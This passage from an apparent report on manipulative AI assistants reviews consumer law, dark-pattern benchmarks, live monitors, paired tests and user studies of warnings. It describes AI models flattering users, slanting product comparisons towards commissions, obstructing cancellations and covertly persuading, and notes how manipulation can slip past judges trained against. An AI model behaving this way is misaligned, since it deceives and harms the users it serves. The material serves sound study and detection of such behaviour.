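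The Commission established the central point by comparing what "verified" led people to believe with what X actually did. It did not need an experiment or an internal memo. In its 2024 preliminary findings, it had also noted that X's practice differed from the industry's. That comparison resembles the rule in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, which compares a design with the standard way of providing the same function.

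A similar comparison would work for some replies. If a travel assistant calls a hotel "verified" or "our best match for you", a tester can ask what verification took place or how the match was calculated. A reply that only describes one hotel more warmly than the others contains no such claim to check.

### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably more useful against polite manipulation by companies. It applies to businesses dealing with consumers, whatever technology they use. Under Article 6, a practice can mislead through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct". Article 7 covers leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The practice must also be likely to cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

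The hay fever reply that left out the cheap tablet could be a misleading omission under this test. The directive takes limits on space into account, so the pharmacy could argue that its assistant had to leave something out. But it would struggle to explain why a longer reply had room for two branded tablets and not for a sentence about the cheap one.

The directive also covers aggressive practices, which pressure people through harassment, coercion or undue influence. One factor to consider is whether a business puts onerous or disproportionate barriers in the way of someone who wants to end a contract. The Iliad process fits that description well, and a broadband company's assistant that asks for one more detail every time a customer tries to leave might fit it too.

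In 2024, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets applied these rules when it fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over *Fortnite*'s item shop. Adverts pressed children to buy with phrases such as "Get it now", and countdown timers falsely suggested that items were about to disappear. Mathur and colleagues found the same sort of timer on shopping sites by returning after the deadline.

The directive does not require intent either. In guidance from 2021, the Commission wrote that a business can break the directive with a dark pattern it did not mean to create. A company could not excuse its assistant's slanted comparison merely by saying that nobody told the model to slant it.

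### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation by AI systems directly, but it sets a high threshold. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if it meets several conditions together:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
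- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques suggests that somebody must have planned the manipulation, but the ban's reference to aim or effect suggests otherwise. In guidelines published two days after the ban took effect, the Commission favours a broad reading, noting that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or rewards without its developer intending it. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on interpretation.

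Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the people affected are. An assistant that steered a lonely teenager away from help during a crisis could plausibly meet the threshold, but one that cost somebody a few euros a month on a phone contract probably would not.

Small losses are harder to classify when a single assistant advises millions of people. The article refers to harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that the losses should be added together. But if a million small overpayments counted as significant harm, the threshold would exclude little of what a popular assistant does. The US test for unfairness is clearer, since small harms to many people can meet it.

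The AI Act's threshold would be a poor definition of manipulation for a detector, because most of the slanted replies in earlier chapters would not meet it. It works better for ranking replies that another method has already flagged.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with dark patterns, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. This followed a 2024 review that found gaps and uncertainty in existing consumer law. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026.

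After a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year. For now, companies that run assistants in the EU have to work with the 2005 directive and the two newer acts.

### Inquiries into chatbots

US regulators have begun to ask about chatbots, but mostly about dangers other than steering. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, with a focus on children and teenagers.

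Several of the FTC's questions bear on manipulation. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could include the kind of internal tests that mattered in the Credit Karma case. But the FTC used a power meant for studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations that anyone broke the law.

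The list also leaves out the makers of most of the apps that tried to keep users from leaving in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai, received an order, but the makers of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Chai did not.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) addresses the subject more directly, by applying the law of deception to what AI systems write. It warns that a company may deceive people if it steers its system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. Companies could avoid this by making clear that they were "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

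In its proposed policy statement, the FTC argues that AI companies promote their products as accurate and useful, so people reasonably expect honest attempts at accurate answers. An undisclosed aim makes that expectation mistaken. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency does not generally have the same concern about hallucinations, because they result from the limits of the technology. A disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what people expect, so putting it deep in the terms of service would not help.

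This reasoning fits a hidden commission well. A user who asks which laptop to buy expects an answer based on the laptops' merits, and an assistant that favours the one that earns its operator a commission has a different objective. The FTC (2026), however, announced the proposal as a response to companies that distort answers for ideological ends. A presidential order had told the agency to explain how the law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC's main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) summarises the agency's position as being that companies may break federal law if they train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

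The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the proposal and rejects the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring tool underrates qualified applicants from one group, correcting it should make it more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposed statement.

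Others consider the FTC's proposal a threat to free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the agency is using "steering" to describe what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers. It also notes that the FTC refused to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 because that would have meant judging the news itself.

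These objections are persuasive where the dispute is about politics or history, because a regulator would have to decide which answer was right. They are weaker where an assistant conceals a commercial interest. A regulator would not have to settle an ideological question to show that a hotel assistant favours hotels that pay a commission, and US law gives misleading commercial speech little protection. The ACLU's comment (2026) makes a related distinction between uses of AI models that are protected speech and uses that are not. A narrower statement about undisclosed payments would probably have met less resistance.

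When the FTC opened the comment period, it did not say whether or when it would issue a final version, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson declined to give details, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Both reports connect the investigation with AI agents that broke into outside systems, and neither mentions manipulation.

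### What a detector can take from the cases

Several of the legal tests translate into questions about a reply. An outsider can answer some of them but not others.

| Test | Question about a reply | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Net impression | What would a reasonable user believe after reading all of it? | The relevant facts, such as a price list |
| Materiality | Would the missing or slanted fact have changed the user's choice? | An experiment with a fuller reply |
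| Equal ease | Is leaving harder than joining? | An account with which to try both |
| Consent | Did the user agree to this charge or change? | The whole conversation and any actions taken |
| Knowledge | Did the company know what the reply did to users? | Internal tests and messages |

Net impression is the most valuable of these because it covers what a detector misses when it checks sentences one at a time. The laptop reply praising the Aster would pass that kind of check. But a student who read the whole reply would think the Aster was lighter and longer-lasting, and a detector designed to assess that overall impression could compare it with the specifications.

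Equal ease is simpler to apply because it doesn't require a theory of what the user wants. If an assistant starts a subscription after one message but takes five to end it, the difference needs an explanation. There may be a good reason, as when a bank checks a customer's identity before closing an account that was quick to open. The test also doesn't apply to advice, where there is nothing to join or leave.

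Some of the orders also describe an acceptable alternative. Amazon may not use a link that says the customer doesn't want free shipping, but it may use "No thanks". A developer who needs pairs of manipulative and neutral wordings can start with these, since a regulator and the company both agreed to them.

Enforcement cases are still a small and unusual sample. Regulators have limited staff and choose cases with large losses and strong evidence, so the examples tend to involve money and flagrant designs. A detector trained on them might recognise an unwanted subscription but miss flattery. The cases also provide few confirmed negative examples, because regulators rarely announce that they have examined a design and found it fair.

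A settlement does not establish that the conduct was illegal. Amazon, Epic Games and Credit Karma all settled, and except for a partial ruling against Amazon, no court decided whether the FTC was right. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. For most of these designs, we can therefore say only that the FTC alleged they were unlawful.

The biggest difference between an FTC investigation and an outside test of an assistant is access to company records. The FTC could demand Amazon's memos and Credit Karma's A/B tests, while an outside tester sees only what the assistant writes. Repeated tests can show that the replies favour one hotel more often than chance would explain, but they cannot show that an employee noticed the pattern and a manager kept it because bookings had gone up.

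## Building a detector for manipulative replies

An outside tester often has only the assistant's replies, and the simplest detectors judge those alone. More reliable methods also need the rest of the conversation, control over the assistant's instructions, or volunteers who read the replies and then make a decision.

### Judging one reply at a time

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges to look for six patterns in 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote sample prompts for each pattern, had language models write more, and reviewed the results, which left them with 660 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once. Three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then scored all 9,240 replies.

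| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Replies showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggests that it is a person or has feelings | 35% |
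| Brand bias | Makes its own company or products look better than rivals | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Is even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average across the six patterns was 48%. Kran and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts, such as requests to rank the leading chatbots, to provoke the behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often users meet dark patterns in ordinary conversations. The figure for sneaking may also depend on how strict the judges were, since almost any summary loses some of the original meaning.

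Harmful generation is a different problem from polite manipulation. The user asks for something like misinformation or criminal advice and the model supplies it, so the victims are mostly outside the conversation. Guard models already screen for such replies. Leaving this category out lowers the average only to about 47%, but it changes how the models compare. For example, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 7.

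The user retention category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers a model's attempts to befriend the user, so a model could get a perfect score on it and still avoid telling people how to cancel a subscription.

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. They ran it on nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025, and had three judges vote on each reply. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. Two of the new categories are much closer to polite manipulation. "Asymmetry abuse", which appeared in 17.8% of replies, means exploiting a user's admitted ignorance to recommend whatever benefits the developer or a third party, as the phone comparison might. "Substantive evasion", which appeared in 37.9%, means diverting attention from a difficult issue instead of answering. The meditation app's reply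 to a request to cancel comes close to this.

The lower average is poor evidence that models have improved. Llama 3 70B, whose published weights have not changed, showed dark patterns in 61% of its DarkBench replies and about 31% of its DarkBench+ replies. For this model at least, the difference must come from the new prompts, categories and judging. Liu and colleagues also excluded replies in which a safety policy made the model refuse, so refusals of the worst prompts did not count as replies without dark patterns.

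Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe the broadest test of 2026 models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They drew 809 desirable and harmful behaviours from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. A language model then played a teenager or an adult in 48,540 conversations with ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

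This test is adversarial too. The simulated user had instructions to make the model fail and to change tactics if it resisted. In a sample of 86 conversations, experts judged that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Many of the harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's homework for them, have little to do with manipulation. So the benchmark shows that recent models still behave badly under pressure, but it doesn't provide a rate of manipulation to compare with DarkBench's.

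### Monitoring a live conversation

A monitor checks conversations as they happen, so its errors affect real users. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* presents SHIELD, a monitor for companion chats. In its test, SHIELD caught 59% of the inappropriate replies, and 63% of its alarms were right. But about one in eight replies there was inappropriate, a far higher share than most services would see. The test also used single prompts written by language models, and one psychotherapist labelled all the replies.

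SHIELD flagged nothing when it ran on Llama Guard 4 instead of a general-purpose model. This supports the suspicion that a guard model trained on a fixed list of hazards will miss manipulation, even if a developer gives it new instructions. General-purpose models did better, and their results depended on how the instructions were worded. SHIELD left 5.2% of replies inappropriate and intervened wrongly in 4.6% of cases when the instructions fully defined the five risks, compared with 9.0% and 2.4% when the instructions only named them.

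*AI Watchdog*, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, monitored longer conversations. Its classifier checked each new exchange for five of DarkBench's six patterns, all except user retention. The researchers tested nine open-weight models on 90 replies, some of which followed a script that called for a dark pattern, and chose Llama 3.3 70B, which scored highest with 92% accuracy. In the experiment itself, its labels matched the script for only about 80% of replies. Some decline was likely, because the highest of nine scores on a small test is probably due partly to luck. The participants' messages may also have been more varied than those in the test.

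The control group shows what these errors would mean in practice. Each participant saw 28 replies, of which 10 were supposed to contain a dark pattern. On average, the classifier missed 1.23 of those 10 and raised 4.83 false alarms on the other 18:

recall = (10 − 1.23) ÷ 10 = 88%

false-positive rate = 4.83 ÷ 18 = 27%

precision = 8.77 ÷ (8.77 + 4.83) = 64%

Now suppose only one reply in a hundred is manipulative. Out of 10,000 replies, the classifier would catch 88 of the 100 manipulative ones and raise about 2,660 false alarms. Its precision would be about 3%, or roughly 30 false alarms for each correct one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 27% to about 0.9% with no loss of recall.

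The script doesn't always match what the replies contained, because GPT-4o wrote them and sometimes departed from its instructions. Two of the researchers read 150 random replies without knowing what the script called for. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 replies scripted to have one and in 2 of the 99 scripted to be neutral. Some of the classifier's apparent misses may therefore have been correct. But if 2% of the neutral replies contained a dark pattern, that would explain at most 0.4 of the 4.83 false alarms per participant.

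The recall may overstate the classifier's ability to detect manipulation. To create brand bias, GPT-4o was instructed to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in a single plain one, and the classifier was instructed to look for exactly that imbalance. A hotel assistant that gives both hotels equal space but leaves out a resort fee would be much harder to catch.

### How often it happens in real use

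The base rate of one in a hundred was an assumption. The nearest real figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, which makes Claude. It covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest so that no person had to read them.

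The ratings measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement, and outright fabrication was much rarer.

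Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development. The table applies the *AI Watchdog* classifier's recall and false-positive rate to some of these figures.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Scripted conversations in *AI Watchdog* | 64% |
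| 8% | Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | 22% |
| 1% | Assumed above | 3% |
| 0.076% | Severe potential for distorted beliefs, all subjects | 0.2% |

These are only illustrations, since the classifier rates single replies and detects different behaviour. But they suggest that a company with few reviewers should start with personal advice, where the same detector would be right far more often.

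Disempowerment potential overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a partner may be giving up too much control, but nobody has manipulated them. The method would also miss a product comparison that left out the cheapest option without saying so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. When they checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95% were within one step on a four-step scale, so the model could still confuse moderate with severe. There seems to be no comparable figure for slanted comparisons or obstructed cancellations in ordinary use.

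### Paired tests

A judge that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless replies can still show that one set of replies is worse than another. In a paired test, the tester changes one thing, collects many replies to each version and compares them. If the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate on both sets, its mistakes make the difference look smaller but can't create one:

gap in flagged replies = true gap × (recall − false-positive rate)

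With the *AI Watchdog* classifier's error rates, a true gap of 30 percentage points between two sets of replies would show up as about 18, provided those rates are the same for both sets. If friendly wording made manipulation harder for the classifier to detect, it would miss more in the set with the friendlier wording.

| What the tester changes | What to compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
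| Swaps two brand names but not the specifications | Which product the assistant recommends | It favours a brand |
| Moves the operator's commission to the other product | Recommendations and caveats | The commission affects the advice |
| Writes "I'm logging off for the night" instead of "Back in five minutes" | Questions, hooks and appeals in the answer | It tries to stop people leaving |
| Asks to cancel instead of to join | Messages needed to get the steps | It obstructs cancellation |

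A test can also vary the user's request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a reason to favour a sponsored option. GPT-4o recommended that option in 45% of its answers. When the user also asked for a neutral comparison table, GPT-4o's rate fell to zero, and the rate was 1% or less on ten of the twelve models. The same model could set out the facts and choose differently when asked, so the sponsored recommendations can't have come from ignorance. Rewriting the operator's instructions lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 26% at best.

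An assistant can slant its advice even without a commercial incentive. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions on matters such as public policy, morality and the choice of technology. Changing which option carries a commission would not reveal this, but changing the opinion the user expresses might. The researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that indicated whether the user agreed with the model. Altering that pattern during the conversation shifted the advice, while control alterations had no such effect. This test requires access to the model's internals, and strong alterations made the writing less fluent.

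### A paired test of the cancellation reply

The meditation app's assistant answered a request to cancel with three reasons to stay and no instructions. One such reply could be an accident. To find out, a tester could set up an imaginary meditation app on the same model, with help pages that explain both how to start an annual plan and how to cancel one. In half of the runs, the operator's instructions would include a line asking the assistant to keep cancellations low. The tester would ask each question 200 times under each set of instructions and count the replies that gave the steps. The results might look like this:

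| Request | Instructions say to keep cancellations low | Replies that give the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start an annual plan | No | 196 of 200 |
| Start an annual plan | Yes | 197 of 200 |
| Cancel an annual plan | No | 188 of 200 |
| Cancel an annual plan | Yes | 112 of 200 |

Without the extra line, the assistant explains cancelling almost as reliably as joining, so it can find the information and use it. With the line, the share of cancellation replies that give the steps falls from 94% to 56%. Replies about joining hardly change, so the drop can't be explained by longer instructions making the assistant less helpful in general. The line widens the gap between joining and cancelling by 38.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 47).

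The judge in this test only has to decide whether a reply contains the steps, which people would rarely disagree about, so it doesn't need a definition of manipulation. The tester could separately count the reasons to stay, since a reply that gives the steps and mentions one relevant drawback may be fair.

An outsider can't edit a commercial app's instructions. Kran and colleagues had the same problem and could not systematically test chatbot products whose instructions are private. An outsider can still compare how easy it is to join and to cancel in the app, as in the legal test of equal ease. If cancelling is much harder, that would be good evidence of obstruction, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was an instruction, the model's training or a missing help page.

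### Does manipulative wording predict an effect?

A paired test shows what an assistant writes under different conditions. Whether the difference matters depends on what people do after reading it.

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how its replies affected people's beliefs and actions. An LLM judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated money, but both changed more beliefs than one-sided information cards did.

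People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, so these tactics seemed to backfire. They were more likely to move towards it if the model had made them doubt their surroundings or had maligned others. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for testing many combinations, so a few of the links may be due to chance.

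Manipulation may still be effective. In the finance and health experiments, the version told to manipulate was more effective on at least one measure of belief, though Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics there because they had checked their judge only on public policy. The eight tactics also leave out flattery and omission. Both versions of the model argued for one side, and their choice of arguments may explain much of their effect without having triggered the judge.

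In the experiments, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so benchmarks that rely on simulated users may overstate how often a model manipulates. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on American volunteers may reveal little about how an assistant affects people elsewhere.

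ImpactBench scores how models behave in simulated conversations. Despite its name, it does not measure real users' decisions or well-being, so it does not fill this gap.

Sharma and colleagues found direct signs of harm in a small share of real conversations. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the assistant's guidance against their own values, typically by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice rarely return to the same conversation to say so.

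For the meditation app, the most useful outcome to measure is whether users who ask to cancel are still paying a month later. The company could randomly send half of these users the cancellation steps and the other half its usual reply, then compare the two groups. It should also ask those who are still paying whether they meant to stay, since some may have been glad to hear about the sleep course.

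### Disagreement among judges and people

Researchers normally check an LLM judge against human labels, but people also disagree about these replies. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.71 between the judge and human annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined the subtler question of how models respond to users who disagree with them. Kappa there was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert, and only 0.54 between two human experts.

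A judge that agrees with people this closely is about as good as one more annotator. That may be enough to compare two models over thousands of replies, but it is a weak basis for accusing a company over a single reply, because a second expert might well have labelled that reply differently.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings weren't random, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups seem to have valued different things. Rating summaries is very different from detecting manipulation, but a similar split might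 occur there if specialists in dark patterns flagged a flattering reply that ordinary users called supportive.

Users who enjoyed the flattery are poor judges of whether it misled them, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, but they know better than a specialist whether they wanted a reminder of their 140-day streak. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges, which tend to agree with one another more than people do, can hide disagreement worth knowing about. A detector could report how many annotators out of ten would probably object to a reply, and the developer or regulator could decide how many are too many.

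Judge models can be biased or inconsistent. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two towards brand bias in Gemini models' replies. ImpactBench's only judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models tested. External experts agreed with its verdicts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the judge three times on the same 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict every time in only 82.5% of them.

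Using judges from several companies, as Kran and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one company's model but doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges share. For example, if none of the three judges has the price list, they will all pass the phone comparison.

### Training a model to satisfy the judge

Developers could train an assistant on a working judge's verdicts, as Kran and colleagues suggest doing with DarkBench. This would probably reduce the patterns that the judge recognises, but it would also reward any manipulation that the judge misses. When the assistant in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tried to escape notice, it still steered many people to sponsored books, but a judge that looked for flat descriptions of the other books would have recorded a large improvement.

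Users' ratings can also be used to judge replies, but they may reward the wrong behaviour because users can only mark down a distortion they have noticed. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

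Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They took 360 invented prompts that were likely to produce disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't much change how often it picked a disempowering one. So this preference model didn't cause the behaviour, at least on these prompts, but training with it probably wouldn't remove it either.

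Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. For example, a developer could train the meditation assistant until the judge stops flagging its replies, and only then run the paired cancellation test. If the instruction to keep cancellations low still reduces the cancellation rate by 38 percentage points, the assistant is as obstructive as before and the judge can no longer detect it.

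## Whether warnings and labels protect users

When a detector flags a reply, the mildest response is to warn the user and let them decide what to do. A mistaken warning does less damage than a wrongly blocked reply, and outsiders can offer warnings without the AI company's help, for example through a browser extension. But a warning is useful only if people act differently because of it.

### What people take for ordinary help

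Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in chat by their effect on users. To study how people read replies that contain them, they interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about 11 short scenarios. Each scenario showed a user's message with two possible replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. The interviewers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one contained a dark pattern. They explained the pattern only to participants who had seen nothing wrong.

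Of 34 participants, 31 objected when an assistant answered a question about the best light for falling asleep with a list of night lights and their prices. Only 17 saw anything wrong with exaggerated praise, and only 19 with a needlessly long answer. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not clearly do better. Shi and colleagues give two inconsistent overall recognition rates, 83% of cases and about 7.5 patterns out of 11 (68%). The higher rate may include people who recognised a pattern only after it was explained.

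Participants who missed a pattern often mistook it for politeness. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and are on a spiritual path, and the assistant replies that it is proud of them. One participant found this heart-warming, then felt deceived after comparing it with the other reply, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider. Others looked only for the answer to the question and ignored how the assistant phrased it. A few trusted the model more than themselves. One said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" when it guessed that she was in the top one or two per cent for intelligence.

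Participants also preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases in which they recognised it as manipulative. The share was about a third for flattery, but only one in 31 for the night lights. One participant knew that the intelligence estimate was inflated but still liked getting a definite number, and such a user would learn nothing new from a warning about flattery.

Participants disagreed about whom to blame. When the assistant posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it made up academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six held the user responsible for believing flattery. One participant said that a disclaimer puts the company in "a grey area". A warning could do the same, because a company that attaches one to a manipulative reply could argue that users who follow the advice are solely responsible for the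 outcome.

The interviews probably made the patterns easier to spot than they would be in ordinary use, where people have no neutral reply for comparison and nobody asks them whether they feel manipulated.

### A warning in the middle of a task

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' *AI Watchdog* experiment tested people while they were busy with other tasks. The 150 American participants planned a week in Paris with an assistant, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The researchers scripted ten of the assistant's 28 replies to contain a dark pattern, using each of five patterns twice. Participants made a choice after each of these ten replies. For example, the assistant described one hotel warmly and gave a cheaper, higher-rated hotel a single plain sentence. Participants could check the prices and ratings by following a link.

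The monitor appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat. In two of the five 30-person groups, it barked when its classifier detected a dark pattern, and a warning gave the suspected pattern and a question about the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write an answer before continuing. Two more groups got no warnings but read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

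| Group | Manipulative replies flagged by participants | Steered choices followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Participants could flag any reply by clicking a small icon, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the ten manipulative replies. Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the steering, by nearly two choices in ten. Half of the group without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with this warning.

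Both briefed groups followed the steering about 12 percentage points less often than the group without help. This difference was not statistically significant, but a larger experiment might show that the effect is real. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't establish that requiring an answer makes a warning worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing an answer may take attention away from the assistant's message, but they did not measure attention.

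### Noticing and resisting

The group with the dismissable warning flagged hardly more replies than the group without help and reported no greater awareness of dark patterns afterwards, but it made different choices. Across all groups, participants were most likely to flag replies in which the assistant claimed to have human memories or sensations. They still followed its suggestions in those cases 73% of the time, almost as often as they did for sycophancy (77%), which they flagged in 4% of replies.

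Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. A busy participant might not bother to click an icon, especially if the dog had already barked at the same reply. Following a suggestion also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the sycophantic replies consisted of a compliment and a suggestion, and the suggestion may have been good. The hotel choice is better evidence of harm because one hotel was both more expensive and lower-rated.

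But the gap also has a simpler explanation. Recognising a compliment as flattery doesn't tell someone whether the museum the assistant recommended is worth a visit. The people who chose between two Murakami novels had the same difficulty, since many knew which book the assistant favoured but had little else to base their choice on. This suggests that teaching people to name manipulative tactics will not protect them unless they can also check the advice. It also means that researchers should judge a warning by what people choose, because a warning could improve scores on a dark-patterns quiz without improving choices, or the reverse.

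### Revealing the assistant's aim

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a label disclosing this makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy using facts and evidence. The chatbot was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated.

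People learned little from the label, since at least 98% of each group correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an even larger effect for warnings about harmful advice. 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim, such as pushing people who wanted help with money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure, and they could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the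 chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

Even so, people who saw the warnings showed no resistance in 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. They more often argued with its claims or asked for other options. As in *AI Watchdog*, a warning could protect people who never confronted the assistant about manipulating them.

"Sponsored" labels had much less effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, although participants also knew that the assistant would promote some products. This may be because the British participants read the chatbot's instructions, while the book buyers learned only which books it was promoting. But this is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

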